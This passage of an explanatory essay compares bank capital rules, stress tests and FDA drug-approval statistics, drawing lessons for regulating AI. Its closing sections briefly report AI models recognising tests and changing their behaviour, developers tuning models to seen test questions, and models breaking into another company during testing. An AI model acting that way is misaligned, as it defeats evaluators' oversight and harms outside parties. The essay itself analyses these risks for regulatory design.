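| Bank's own models | 8% of $350 million | $28 million |
| Leverage minimum | 3% of $1,000 million | $30 million |
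| Output floor at 72.5% | 8% of $435 million | $34.8 million |
| Standard weights in full | 8% of $600 million | $48 million |

The bank must meet the strictest rule that applies, which here is the output floor. If it held mostly government bonds, the strictest rule would be the leverage minimum. The floor constrains banks that understate their risk, while the leverage minimum constrains those that accumulate supposedly safe assets. Optimistic models can still reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets, but by at most 27.5 percent of the standard amount.

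The EU is phasing in the floor, from 50 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026 and 72.5 percent in 2030, with temporary relief for some mortgages and for companies without a credit rating. At 55 percent, the example bank's floor is $330 million, which is below the figure from its own models, so it has no effect. Until the floor rises, the 3 percent leverage minimum is the stricter limit.

When limits overlap like this, the effect of any one of them can be hard to predict. Clerc, Lecarpentier and Pouvelle (2025) studied 54 French banks and found four pairs of requirements that jointly affected how fast lending grew. Most of the pairs included the leverage ratio.

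The United States has a stricter floor. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, large banks that use their own models must hold at least as much capital as the standard approach requires, which is $48 million for the example bank. Regulators also base part of the requirement on losses in supervisory stress scenarios.

However, regulators have recently relaxed the leverage rule for the largest banks. These banks had needed a ratio of at least 5 percent, made up of a 3 percent minimum and a fixed two-point addition, with commitments outside the balance sheet also counted. In November 2025 regulators replaced the fixed addition with a generally smaller one that depends on each bank's importance to the financial system, and the change took full effect in April 2026. They mainly argued that the old rule discouraged banks from holding and trading government bonds, which carry little risk but count in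 full towards the leverage ratio.

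## Bank stress tests

A capital ratio shows how much loss a bank could absorb today, while a stress test estimates how much capital the bank would have left after a severe recession. Stress tests helped end a banking panic in 2009, but some institutions that did well on other stress tests needed rescue within months.

### From scenario to requirement

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests the country's largest banks every year. Each test starts with a hypothetical scenario. The 2026 scenario was a global recession in which unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell 30 percent and commercial property prices fell 39 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

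Statistical models then estimate how many of each bank's borrowers would default, how much the bank would lose on each default and how much it would still earn from interest and fees. Adding these earnings to the bank's capital and subtracting the losses gives its capital in each quarter of the scenario.

As the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains, each bank must hold a "stress capital buffer" equal to the fall in its risk-weighted capital ratio to its lowest point in the test, plus a year of planned dividends. The buffer is at least 2.5 percent and is added to a 4.5 percent minimum, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The most important banks also face a surcharge. A bank that falls below its total requirement must limit dividends and share buybacks.

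The example bank from the previous section is far too small for the real test, but the arithmetic is the same. It has $50 million of capital and $600 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8.3 percent. It holds $400 million in mortgages and $400 million in company loans. Suppose it would earn $18 million before losses during the recession and plans to pay $3 million in dividends.

| | Company loans lose 6% | Company loans lose 7.5% |
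|---|---|---|
| Starting capital plus income | $68 million | $68 million |
| Mortgage losses (3%) | $12 million | $12 million |
| Company loan losses | $24 million | $30 million |
| Capital at the lowest point | $32 million | $26 million |
| Fall in the ratio | 3 points | 4 points |
| Planned dividends | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Required ratio, with the 4.5% minimum | 8% | 9% |
| Required capital | $48 million | $54 million |

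The bank has $2 million to spare at the lower loss rate and is $4 million short at the higher one. The bank is the same in both columns, and only one estimate in the regulator's model changes, which helps explain why banks want to know how the model works.

### Why the 2009 test was believed

In early 2009 investors did not know which American banks were solvent, and many assumed the worst. Regulators tested the 19 largest and published the results bank by bank that May. Ten needed a total of about $75 billion in new capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America (Wagner and Aversa, 2009, *10 big banks need to raise $75B in new capital*).

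Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to lead the Fed's supervision of banks, credits the test with restoring confidence in the banks, helping them raise capital and restarting lending (*Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, 2025).

The scenario was not especially harsh. It assumed that unemployment would average 8.9 percent in 2009, and it actually averaged 9.3 percent. But the ten banks that fell short had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever investors would not. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) argue in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* that the test's credibility came directly from this promise, because without it those banks would almost certainly have suffered runs. No bank used the Treasury's programme, although the car lender GMAC received more public money through another one.

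The public backing also let regulators be honest. They could announce a large shortfall because they had a way to fill it.

### European banks that passed

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland asked for an international bailout, largely because of its banks' losses.

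Investors were most worried about the bonds of indebted governments such as Greece. The supervisors counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading but largely ignored the risk to bonds that banks planned to keep until they matured, which made up most of the banks' government bonds.

A year later the new European Banking Authority tested 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed with a capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario, against a pass mark of 5 percent. By October it needed a rescue. It depended on short-term loans and could no longer get them. The test measured whether a bank had enough capital, not whether lenders would keep renewing its loans, and the scenario did not include a government default.

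European supervisors had less freedom than American supervisors to report bad news. No common European fund could put money directly into a weak bank, so governments already struggling to borrow would have had to cover a large shortfall.

Ireland's experience suggests that investors take a stress test more seriously when money is available for the banks that need it. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a new test with outside consultants and found that four banks needed €24 billion. By then the country's bailout included money for the banks, and investors took this result much more seriously than the passing results of the year before.

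The European Banking Authority published about 3,000 figures for each bank in 2011. Analysts who thought the scenario too mild could add losses on government bonds and recalculate the result.

### The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac model

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. In mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Their stress test was the only one that American regulators had tied to capital requirements before the crisis. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the test's main component in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* to find out what went wrong.

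A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and told it to design a stress test for them. The companies had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus another 30 percent of that amount for management and operational risks. They also had to meet a simple minimum of 2.5 percent of their assets plus 0.45 percent of the mortgages they guaranteed.

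OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the model, which took effect in 2002. Experts called it "state of the art". In a paper that Fannie Mae published, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, through June 2008. On 6 September the government declared them insolvent and took control. The rescue cost $187.5 billion.

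#### A model that stood still

OFHEO estimated its model of borrower behavior using mortgages made between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated the model, although lending practices changed considerably.

To separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario, Frame and colleagues gave OFHEO's model the actual path of house prices and interest rates. The model still forecast that only about 0.5 percent of the companies' standard 30-year mortgages would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008.

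Re-estimating the same model every quarter on the previous seven years of data roughly halved its errors after 2006. One reason was that small down payments had become much riskier. In the original data, someone who had borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's price was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, the figure in the re-estimated model was 16 times.

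Frame and colleagues also added information OFHEO had left out, such as credit scores, local unemployment and county-level house prices. They then ran the ten-year stress test with each version and compared the projected losses with the companies' 0.45 percent capital requirement for guaranteed mortgages.

| Version of the model | When projected losses passed 0.45% | Projected losses at the time of the rescue |
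|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated with added information | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

The original model gave its first warning in the quarter when the companies collapsed. The best version would have given OFHEO more than a year to act. But forcing the companies to raise capital or shrink would have made mortgages harder to get and might have worsened the crisis.

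#### A gentle scenario and a missing assumption

OFHEO based the house prices in its stress test on a regional slump in and around Texas in the 1980s. In that scenario prices fell 11 percent from their peak, compared with 18 percent in the real crash. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for underestimating the fall, because the crash had no precedent in the data and a scenario harsh enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saved.

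The timing of the scenario deserves harsher criticism. House prices in it rose by about 2 percent over the first ten quarters before they fell, even though new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. If the test had used the actual path of prices and the best version of the model, it would have shown a capital shortage in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue.

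Even this improved test had a serious gap, because it covered only mortgages that the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. According to the improved test, the companies would have needed no capital to survive the same crash two years earlier, which is hard to believe. Government auditors had considered the problem in 2002 and advised against including future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative.

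#### Why OFHEO did not update it

The 1992 law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test, publish it and describe it precisely enough for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO took this to mean publishing every equation and number. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to predict their own requirements. Any material change would then have required another round of consultation and approval by other agencies.

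It would also have meant a fight with the companies, which spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its 2005 budget came with a condition that the agency replace its director before spending the money.

The case is strong evidence that publishing a model can freeze it, but weak evidence that doing so leads to gaming. In their 2013 draft, Frame and colleagues wrote that disclosure let the companies take risks the model did not capture well, such as lending to people with poor credit histories. The 2015 version says only that disclosure "would have allowed" this, and its data show fairly modest changes in the quality of new loans. The companies also had little need to game the test, since Freddie Mac's requirement under it stayed below 2 percent of assets from 2003 to 2007, while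 the simple minimum required 3 to 4.5 percent.

### The wrong kind of recession in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed within two months in spring 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. When rates then rose sharply, those bonds lost value. After the bank sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day.

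The Federal Reserve's recent tests had not included a sharp rise in interest rates. The Fed based its main scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, in which rates typically fell. Suppose the example bank's $200 million of government bonds lose about 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. If rates fell by two points, as they might in the main scenario, the bonds would gain about $24 million. If rates rose by three points, the bonds would lose about $36 million, which is most of the bank's capital.

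None of the three banks had ever taken the Federal Reserve's test, so a different scenario would not have caught them directly. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that its first test was not due until 2024. Even if it had been tested earlier, the standard scenario would probably have made it look safer than it was. The Federal Reserve had been able to add unusual risks to the scenario under its own policy since 2013, and inflation was already at a 40-year high when it set the 2022 scenario. A regulator who carefully measures how a bank would fare in one plausible recession learns little about the bank if its main weakness is something else.

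### Should banks see the test?

The Federal Reserve had long published its scenarios and results, but only part of the models that calculated the results from the scenarios. Banks objected that they could not check the calculation that set their capital requirements. In the example, if the model wrongly put mortgage losses at 5 percent instead of 3 percent, the bank would need $8 million more capital and would have no way to find the mistake.

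According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, criticized the stress tests for "limited transparency", results that varied unreasonably from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. Waller (2025) says in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that outside comments would improve the models. The Federal Reserve also argued that banks could plan better, and therefore lend more, if they knew how much capital each line of business would require.

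Barr (2025) thinks publishing the models will make them worse. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* predicts less cautious modelling, gaming by banks and an "ossified exercise" that gives illusory comfort. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the published models an "answer key". In remarks reported by Banking Dive, she also objected to making the requirement more predictable: "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

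A bank could game a published model without lying. If the model assumed the same loss rate for restaurants and water companies, the bank could lend more to restaurants, which are riskier and pay more interest. Basel I's fixed weights similarly gave banks a reason to keep their riskiest loans. A bank that cannot see the model has to worry that the model assumes higher losses for restaurants.

Disclosing a model lets outsiders correct its errors, but they may not do so. The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac model was public for years, and prominent economists who examined it praised it. Its critics needed the authority to change it as well as access to it.

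### What the Federal Reserve decided

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its models. Banking and business groups sued that month. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* recounts their argument that keeping the models secret broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make rules.

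In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October it published the models for comment, along with a plan to publish them every year and to consult on scenarios and any material changes to the models. It also proposed taking its snapshot of each bank's balance sheet earlier, before the scenarios go out for comment. This should stop banks from rearranging their assets at the last minute to suit a scenario, but it does not stop them from adapting slowly to a model that changes little.

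In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took the consultation comments into account. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objected that this froze the buffers at "outdated levels" and said that recent changes to the models had made the test easier.

All 32 banks stayed above the minimum that June. Their combined capital fell by less than in any test since a 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). The banks may have become stronger, but the models had changed too, so the result alone cannot show how much stronger.

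The Federal Reserve adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against. The fullest account is 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The final rules closely follow the 2025 proposals, and averaging starts in 2028. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, which makes it harder for banks to prepare for a single shock.

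The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone could halve the swings. Each new result replaces the one from two years earlier and counts for half of the average, so if results varied independently from year to year, the typical change would be half as large. But averaging also makes requirements respond more slowly to changes in risk. If the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio rose from three points to five because the bank had taken more risk, the buffer would reflect a fall of only four points in the first year.

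Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the campaign group Better Markets, would go further than Barr and stop using the test to set capital requirements, keeping it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. Regulators could then change the scenarios freely, since a surprising result would lead to questions instead of an automatic increase in required capital. But a bank could also find the result easier to ignore.

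An AI regulator could publish the threats it tests for, its scoring rules, the results and old test questions, but keep the current questions secret, since developers can tune models to questions they have seen. An independent reviewer with access to the secret questions could hear appeals from developers who think a result is wrong. The regulator would also need the power to replace questions and add new threats quickly, without a full consultation each time. It would need a plan for what happens when an important model fails.

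## Statistical rules in drug approval

Unlike bank regulators, who can only simulate a crisis, drug regulators can demand an experiment. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and see which group does better. For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, used a crude rule that a company generally needed two successful trials for approval.

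### The two-trial rule

Until 1962, American companies only had to show that a new drug was safe. That year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in other countries, Congress also required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug works. Congress did not specify how many investigations, but the FDA generally took the plural to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own, according to its draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019).

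The law didn't set a statistical standard either. By convention, a trial succeeds if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the trial. Half of that 5 percent covers results in which the drug looks harmful, so a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking helpful. The chance that it looks helpful in two independent trials is

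0.025² = 0.000625

or 1 in 1,600.

This assumes that the company runs only two trials. If it may run five and rely on the best two, a useless drug passes whenever at least two of the five succeed, which has a probability of

1 − 0.975⁵ − (5 × 0.025 × 0.975⁴) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percent. With ten trials the figure is 2.5 percent, and the two-trial rule then gives no more protection than a single trial would.

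The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works:

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless share of approvals, one trial | Useless share of approvals, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

If companies mostly test promising drugs, the second trial prevents few mistakes. If they test many long shots, it prevents a lot of them.

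A second trial can also expose an error that affected only the first, such as careless record-keeping at one hospital. It gives less protection against a flaw that both trials share. If a company compares its drug with an outdated treatment in each trial, both may succeed even though the drug is no better than what doctors now use.

### Unpublished trials and changed outcomes

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues compared the agency's view of antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. They obtained FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs and looked for each trial in the published literature.

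The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, or 51 percent, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were reported as not positive. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

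The FDA could see the difference because companies had sent it their plans before the trials, so its reviewers could check whether the published analysis was the planned one. The drugs did have some effect, since 74 trials of useless drugs would produce about two successes, and these trials produced 38. But the agency could approve an antidepressant that had two successful trials and several unsuccessful ones, and few doctors would hear about the failures. An AI developer that publishes only its favourable test results leaves outsiders in much the same position as those doctors.

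The main fix was to make researchers register their trials in advance. A public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and a 2007 law made it compulsory for most drug trials. Researchers have to name the primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked, before they know which measurement will look best.

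Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 25 published later were all registered, and only two of them showed such a benefit. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which researchers might have presented as the main result had the trials not been registered.

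Registration probably explains part of this fall. The comparison cannot show how much, because ordinary heart care also improved over the period, which left new treatments less room to help.

Registration has not completely solved the problem. When Turner and colleagues repeated their study for four newer antidepressants in 2022, journals had openly reported only seven of the 15 trials without a positive result, up from three of 36 in the original study. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that, on average, their results were made public after the one-year legal deadline.

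### Predicting liver failure from a few cases

Trials measure common effects much better than rare ones. By the rule of three, a company would need to find no cases of liver failure among 30,000 patients to show that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000.

Hy's law requires fewer patients because it uses a milder injury as a warning. Its namesake, the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman, noticed that when a drug damaged a patient's liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, the patient had at least a 10 percent chance of dying. Under FDA guidance from 2009, a case counts if liver enzymes in the blood reach three times the normal limit, bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice) exceeds twice the limit, and doctors find no other explanation, such as a blocked bile duct or viral hepatitis. The agency considers one case in a company's trials worrying and two a strong sign that the drug will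 cause severe liver injury once many people take it.

The diabetes drug troglitazone had two such cases among about 2,500 trial patients, or one in 1,250. If a tenth of such cases progress to liver failure, about one in 12,500 patients would suffer it, a rate too low for a trial of that size to measure directly. Troglitazone went on sale in 1997, and its maker withdrew it in 2000 after dozens of patients suffered liver failure.

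Hy's law works with very little information because mild and severe cases are stages of the same liver injury, and because doctors have been able to compare its predictions with patients' later outcomes on many drugs. A similar rule for AI would need a minor failure that reliably comes before a catastrophic one. Nobody can check such a rule yet, because there have been no AI catastrophes to compare it with.

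### The dose-finding rule that outlived better methods

Cancer researchers have long used another crude rule, called 3+3, to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. They give a dose to three patients. If none has a severe side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one has a severe side effect, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of them does. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, the researchers stop raising the dose and usually choose the next lower one.

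Suppose a dose causes severe side effects in 30 percent of patients. The researchers will go past it if none of the first three patients is affected, or if one is and the next three are fine:

0.7³ + (3 × 0.3 × 0.7²) × 0.7³ ≈ 0.49

They will therefore give the next patients a higher dose about 49 percent of the time. If the dose harms half of all patients, they will still raise it 17 percent of the time.

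Six patients provide little information under any method, and 3+3 also ignores the results at other doses. In 1990 John O'Quigley and colleagues proposed fitting a curve that relates dose to the risk of side effects. Researchers update the curve as results come in and give the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target. In simulations, such designs usually identify the right dose more often than 3+3 does and treat fewer patients at doses too low to help them.

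Few researchers switched. André Rogatko and colleagues reviewed 1,235 early cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006 and found that only 20 used a design of this kind. Doctors can run a 3+3 trial without a statistician, and the committees that approve trials know what to expect from one. The rule also looks cautious, since it tests each dose on a small group and stops raising the dose after two patients have serious side effects.

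A newer design called BOIN keeps most of that convenience. Statisticians calculate two cut-offs before the trial starts. If the target rate of severe side effects is 30 percent, researchers raise the dose when no more than about 24 percent of patients at the current dose have had them, and lower it when more than about 36 percent have. Working out the cut-offs took a fair amount of mathematics, but doctors only have to compare a percentage with them. The FDA endorsed the design for dose-finding in 2021.

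### Should every disease have the same significance level?

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat argue against using one significance level for every disease. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, while rejecting an effective one leaves them without treatment. A stricter threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each error does, which varies between diseases.

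Suppose companies test 100 drugs, half of which work, in trials of moderate size. With the usual 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug passes, each effective drug has about a 29 percent chance of failing its trial. If the regulator lets 25 percent of useless drugs pass, only about 3 percent of effective drugs fail:

| | 2.5% level | 25% level |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 1.25 | 12.5 |
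| Effective drugs rejected | 14.7 | 1.7 |
| Total cost if a wrong rejection is five times as bad | 75 | 21 |
| Total cost if a wrong approval is five times as bad | 21 | 64 |

Harm is measured in units of the less serious error. The lenient level does much better for a fatal disease with no treatment, where wrongly rejecting a drug is usually the worse error, while the strict level does much better for a mild disease with good treatments.

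Isakov and colleagues made this calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States, using data on how much death and disability each causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best level was between about 24 and 28 percent. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, stricter than the standard 2.5 percent.

The argument is convincing if the quality of the drugs tested stays the same when the threshold changes, but it might fall under a lenient threshold, which makes it profitable to test bad drugs. Suppose a trial costs $30 million. At the 2.5 percent level, testing a drug the company knows is useless makes money on average only if approval is worth more than $1.2 billion. At the 25 percent level, that figure drops to $120 million. The economist Aleksey Tetenov used this kind of reasoning in 2016 to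 explain why a regulator might choose a strict level even if it strongly wants to avoid rejecting good drugs.

A fixed threshold is also harder to lobby against. If the threshold depends on how bad the disease is, each company has a reason to argue that its disease is exceptional, and desperate patients may support the company. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, calls for the FDA to apply "rigorous and consistent approval standards for all new products" instead of choosing standards case by case.

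A published schedule of significance levels could answer much of this objection. The regulator would set the level for each class of disease before any company applied, based on the harm from each kind of error and the effect on companies' incentives. It would still have to decide which diseases belong in which class, but companies could not reopen that decision after seeing their results.

### Surrogate endpoints

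A trial also needs a suitable measure of success. In its guidance, the FDA prefers clinical endpoints, which reflect how patients feel, function or survive. These can take years to measure, so many trials use a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or blood sugar, that is supposed to predict the clinical one.

For ordinary approval, the FDA accepts surrogates that researchers have shown to predict a specific benefit. For accelerated approval, the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must run a further trial after the drug goes on sale.

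Sometimes a surrogate works very well. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the example of the leukaemia drug imatinib. The FDA approved it in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts, and American death rates from the disease later fell sharply.

However, a drug can improve a surrogate and still kill patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Researchers tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo in about 1,500 patients whose heartbeats the drugs had steadied. In groups of about equal size, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo. Trials that measured only heartbeat would not have revealed these extra deaths, however many succeeded.

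In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Only one of its two main trials had found a benefit to patients' thinking, and the agency's outside advisers had opposed approval. The manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024.

Surrogate endpoints are now routine in some fields. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a finding in the medical journal *JAMA* that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were ordinary approvals for additional uses, based on surrogate endpoints. Companies with ordinary approval are generally under less pressure to find out whether patients live longer than those with accelerated approval are.

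Requiring further studies does not guarantee that companies will finish them. For drugs approved in 2008, Moore and Furberg found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies and had submitted another eight for review. Once a drug is on sale, the company has much less to gain from another trial and may have a lot to lose.

### One trial by default

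In 1997 Congress loosened the two-trial rule by letting the FDA accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug works or results from similar drugs. By 2020 more than half of the 49 new medicines approved had only one pivotal trial (one meant to provide the main evidence for approval), according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on a single study.

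In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. They accepted that two trials cut the chance of a false positive from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but said this mainly protects against approving inert substances. They argued that companies now usually know how a drug works and can measure its effects in the body before a pivotal trial starts, that reviewers could examine one trial more carefully, and that a badly designed trial proves little however often a company repeats it.

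They are right about design, but they seem too confident in the science. According to the industry group BIO, about 42 percent of drug programmes that reached the last stage of trials between 2011 and 2020 did not advance to an application for approval. Some failed for commercial reasons, but many drugs that made good biological sense did not help patients.

Dropping the second trial also changes companies' incentives. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. If a company had to win two trials at $30 million each, and ran the second only after winning the first, testing a useless drug would pay only if approval was worth more than about $49 billion. With one trial, the threshold is $1.2 billion, which some drugs exceed. The confirmatory evidence therefore has to provide much of the protection against useless drugs that the second trial used to provide.

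A single trial could offer the same protection against chance as two ordinary trials if the FDA required a p-value below 0.00125 instead of 0.05. It would need about 20 percent fewer patients than the two trials combined to have the same overall chance of detecting an effective drug, but it would not protect against errors specific to that trial.

Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Makary left in May, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner (Al-Faruque (2026), *Trump confirms Makary is out at FDA*). At a hearing in July, Congresswoman Diana DeGette complained that companies and researchers had been "left in the dark" about the agency's current policy (DeGette (2026), *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). That month Diamantas backed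 away from some of the policies Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

The one-trial policy survived in a more official form. On 24 June the agency published a revised draft guidance, again called *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which describes how a company can qualify with one trial. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the company will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence. The new draft drops the 2019 draft's statement that two trials would be more convincing than one. FDA reviewers may still recommend a second trial. If a company runs several, a result showing no effect can count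 against the successful ones, which helps prevent the company from running five trials and relying only on the best two.

The draft also moves some way towards the position of Isakov and colleagues. For diseases that are severe, rare or lack good treatments, the FDA may accept more than a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug passes, if the company justifies the level and agrees on it with the agency before the trial. The public could comment until 22 September. The draft is not binding, and the law has not changed.

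In January 2026 the FDA had also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods. Before a trial, researchers using these methods state how likely they think various effects are, then use the results to update those probabilities. In the earlier example, a drug that started with a 50 percent chance of working has a 97 percent chance after one successful trial, but a drug that started at 10 percent has only an 80 percent chance. Bayesian methods can therefore use earlier evidence, such as adult trials of a drug that a company now wants to test in children.

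The company might choose flattering starting probabilities, as German banks chose flattering estimates of default. To limit this risk, the June guidance calls for companies to agree the starting probabilities and the standard for success with the FDA while designing the trial. That stops a company from changing its assumptions later, but reviewers still have to judge whether the assumptions were reasonable.

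### Approval as a model for AI

Several politicians and researchers have called for an "FDA for AI". In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that the FDA's power comes from combining compulsory testing with a veto. Companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would because they can't sell the drug without approval. They also have a reason to behave well over many years, since they will need approval for their next drugs. None of the AI laws in Europe, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

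The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients who took the same thing. Companies and users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after its release, so it is often unclear whether earlier test results still apply. Carpenter and Ezell also note that an unapproved drug on a shelf poses little danger, but that someone could steal an unreleased model. OpenAI's models broke into another company during testing, so a veto only at release would have come too late.

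Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how often it occurs and how often it kills. The worst harms from AI may not have happened yet, and researchers cannot count cases of a harm that nobody has defined. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch perhaps the most important obstacle. AI models can also recognise tests and change their behaviour, whereas a drug's effect on the liver does not depend on whether the patient is in a trial.

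A drug mainly harms the people who take it, but a person with a dangerous AI model can harm people in countries where regulators have banned it. Drug regulators also get a lot of help from the outside doctors involved in hospital trials, and from prescribers and insurers, who make it hard to sell an unapproved drug. AI companies, by contrast, run many of their tests privately on their own computers. The EU requires companies to notify the Commission about large models, so regulators are less likely to be unaware of one, but they still do not see every test.

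AI development also moves faster than drug trials. A pivotal trial can take years, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved the previous version. A regulator that required similar evidence for AI models would often finish judging a model after its developer had replaced it.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to act against products already on sale, and Congress required review before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators, doctors and statisticians worked out the testing methods along the way. AI regulators could also begin with lighter rules and learn from them. But, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, a severe enough disaster might leave no chance to learn. Drug law advanced largely through disasters that killed or injured many people, but society could recover from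 them.

Some of the FDA's methods do not depend on the power to block a product. A regulator could require AI developers to register each important evaluation before running it, state what result would count as a failure, and report every attempt. This would serve the same purpose as a trial registry and let outsiders see how many versions of a model failed before one passed. It would work only if developers could not run the test in secret before registering it.

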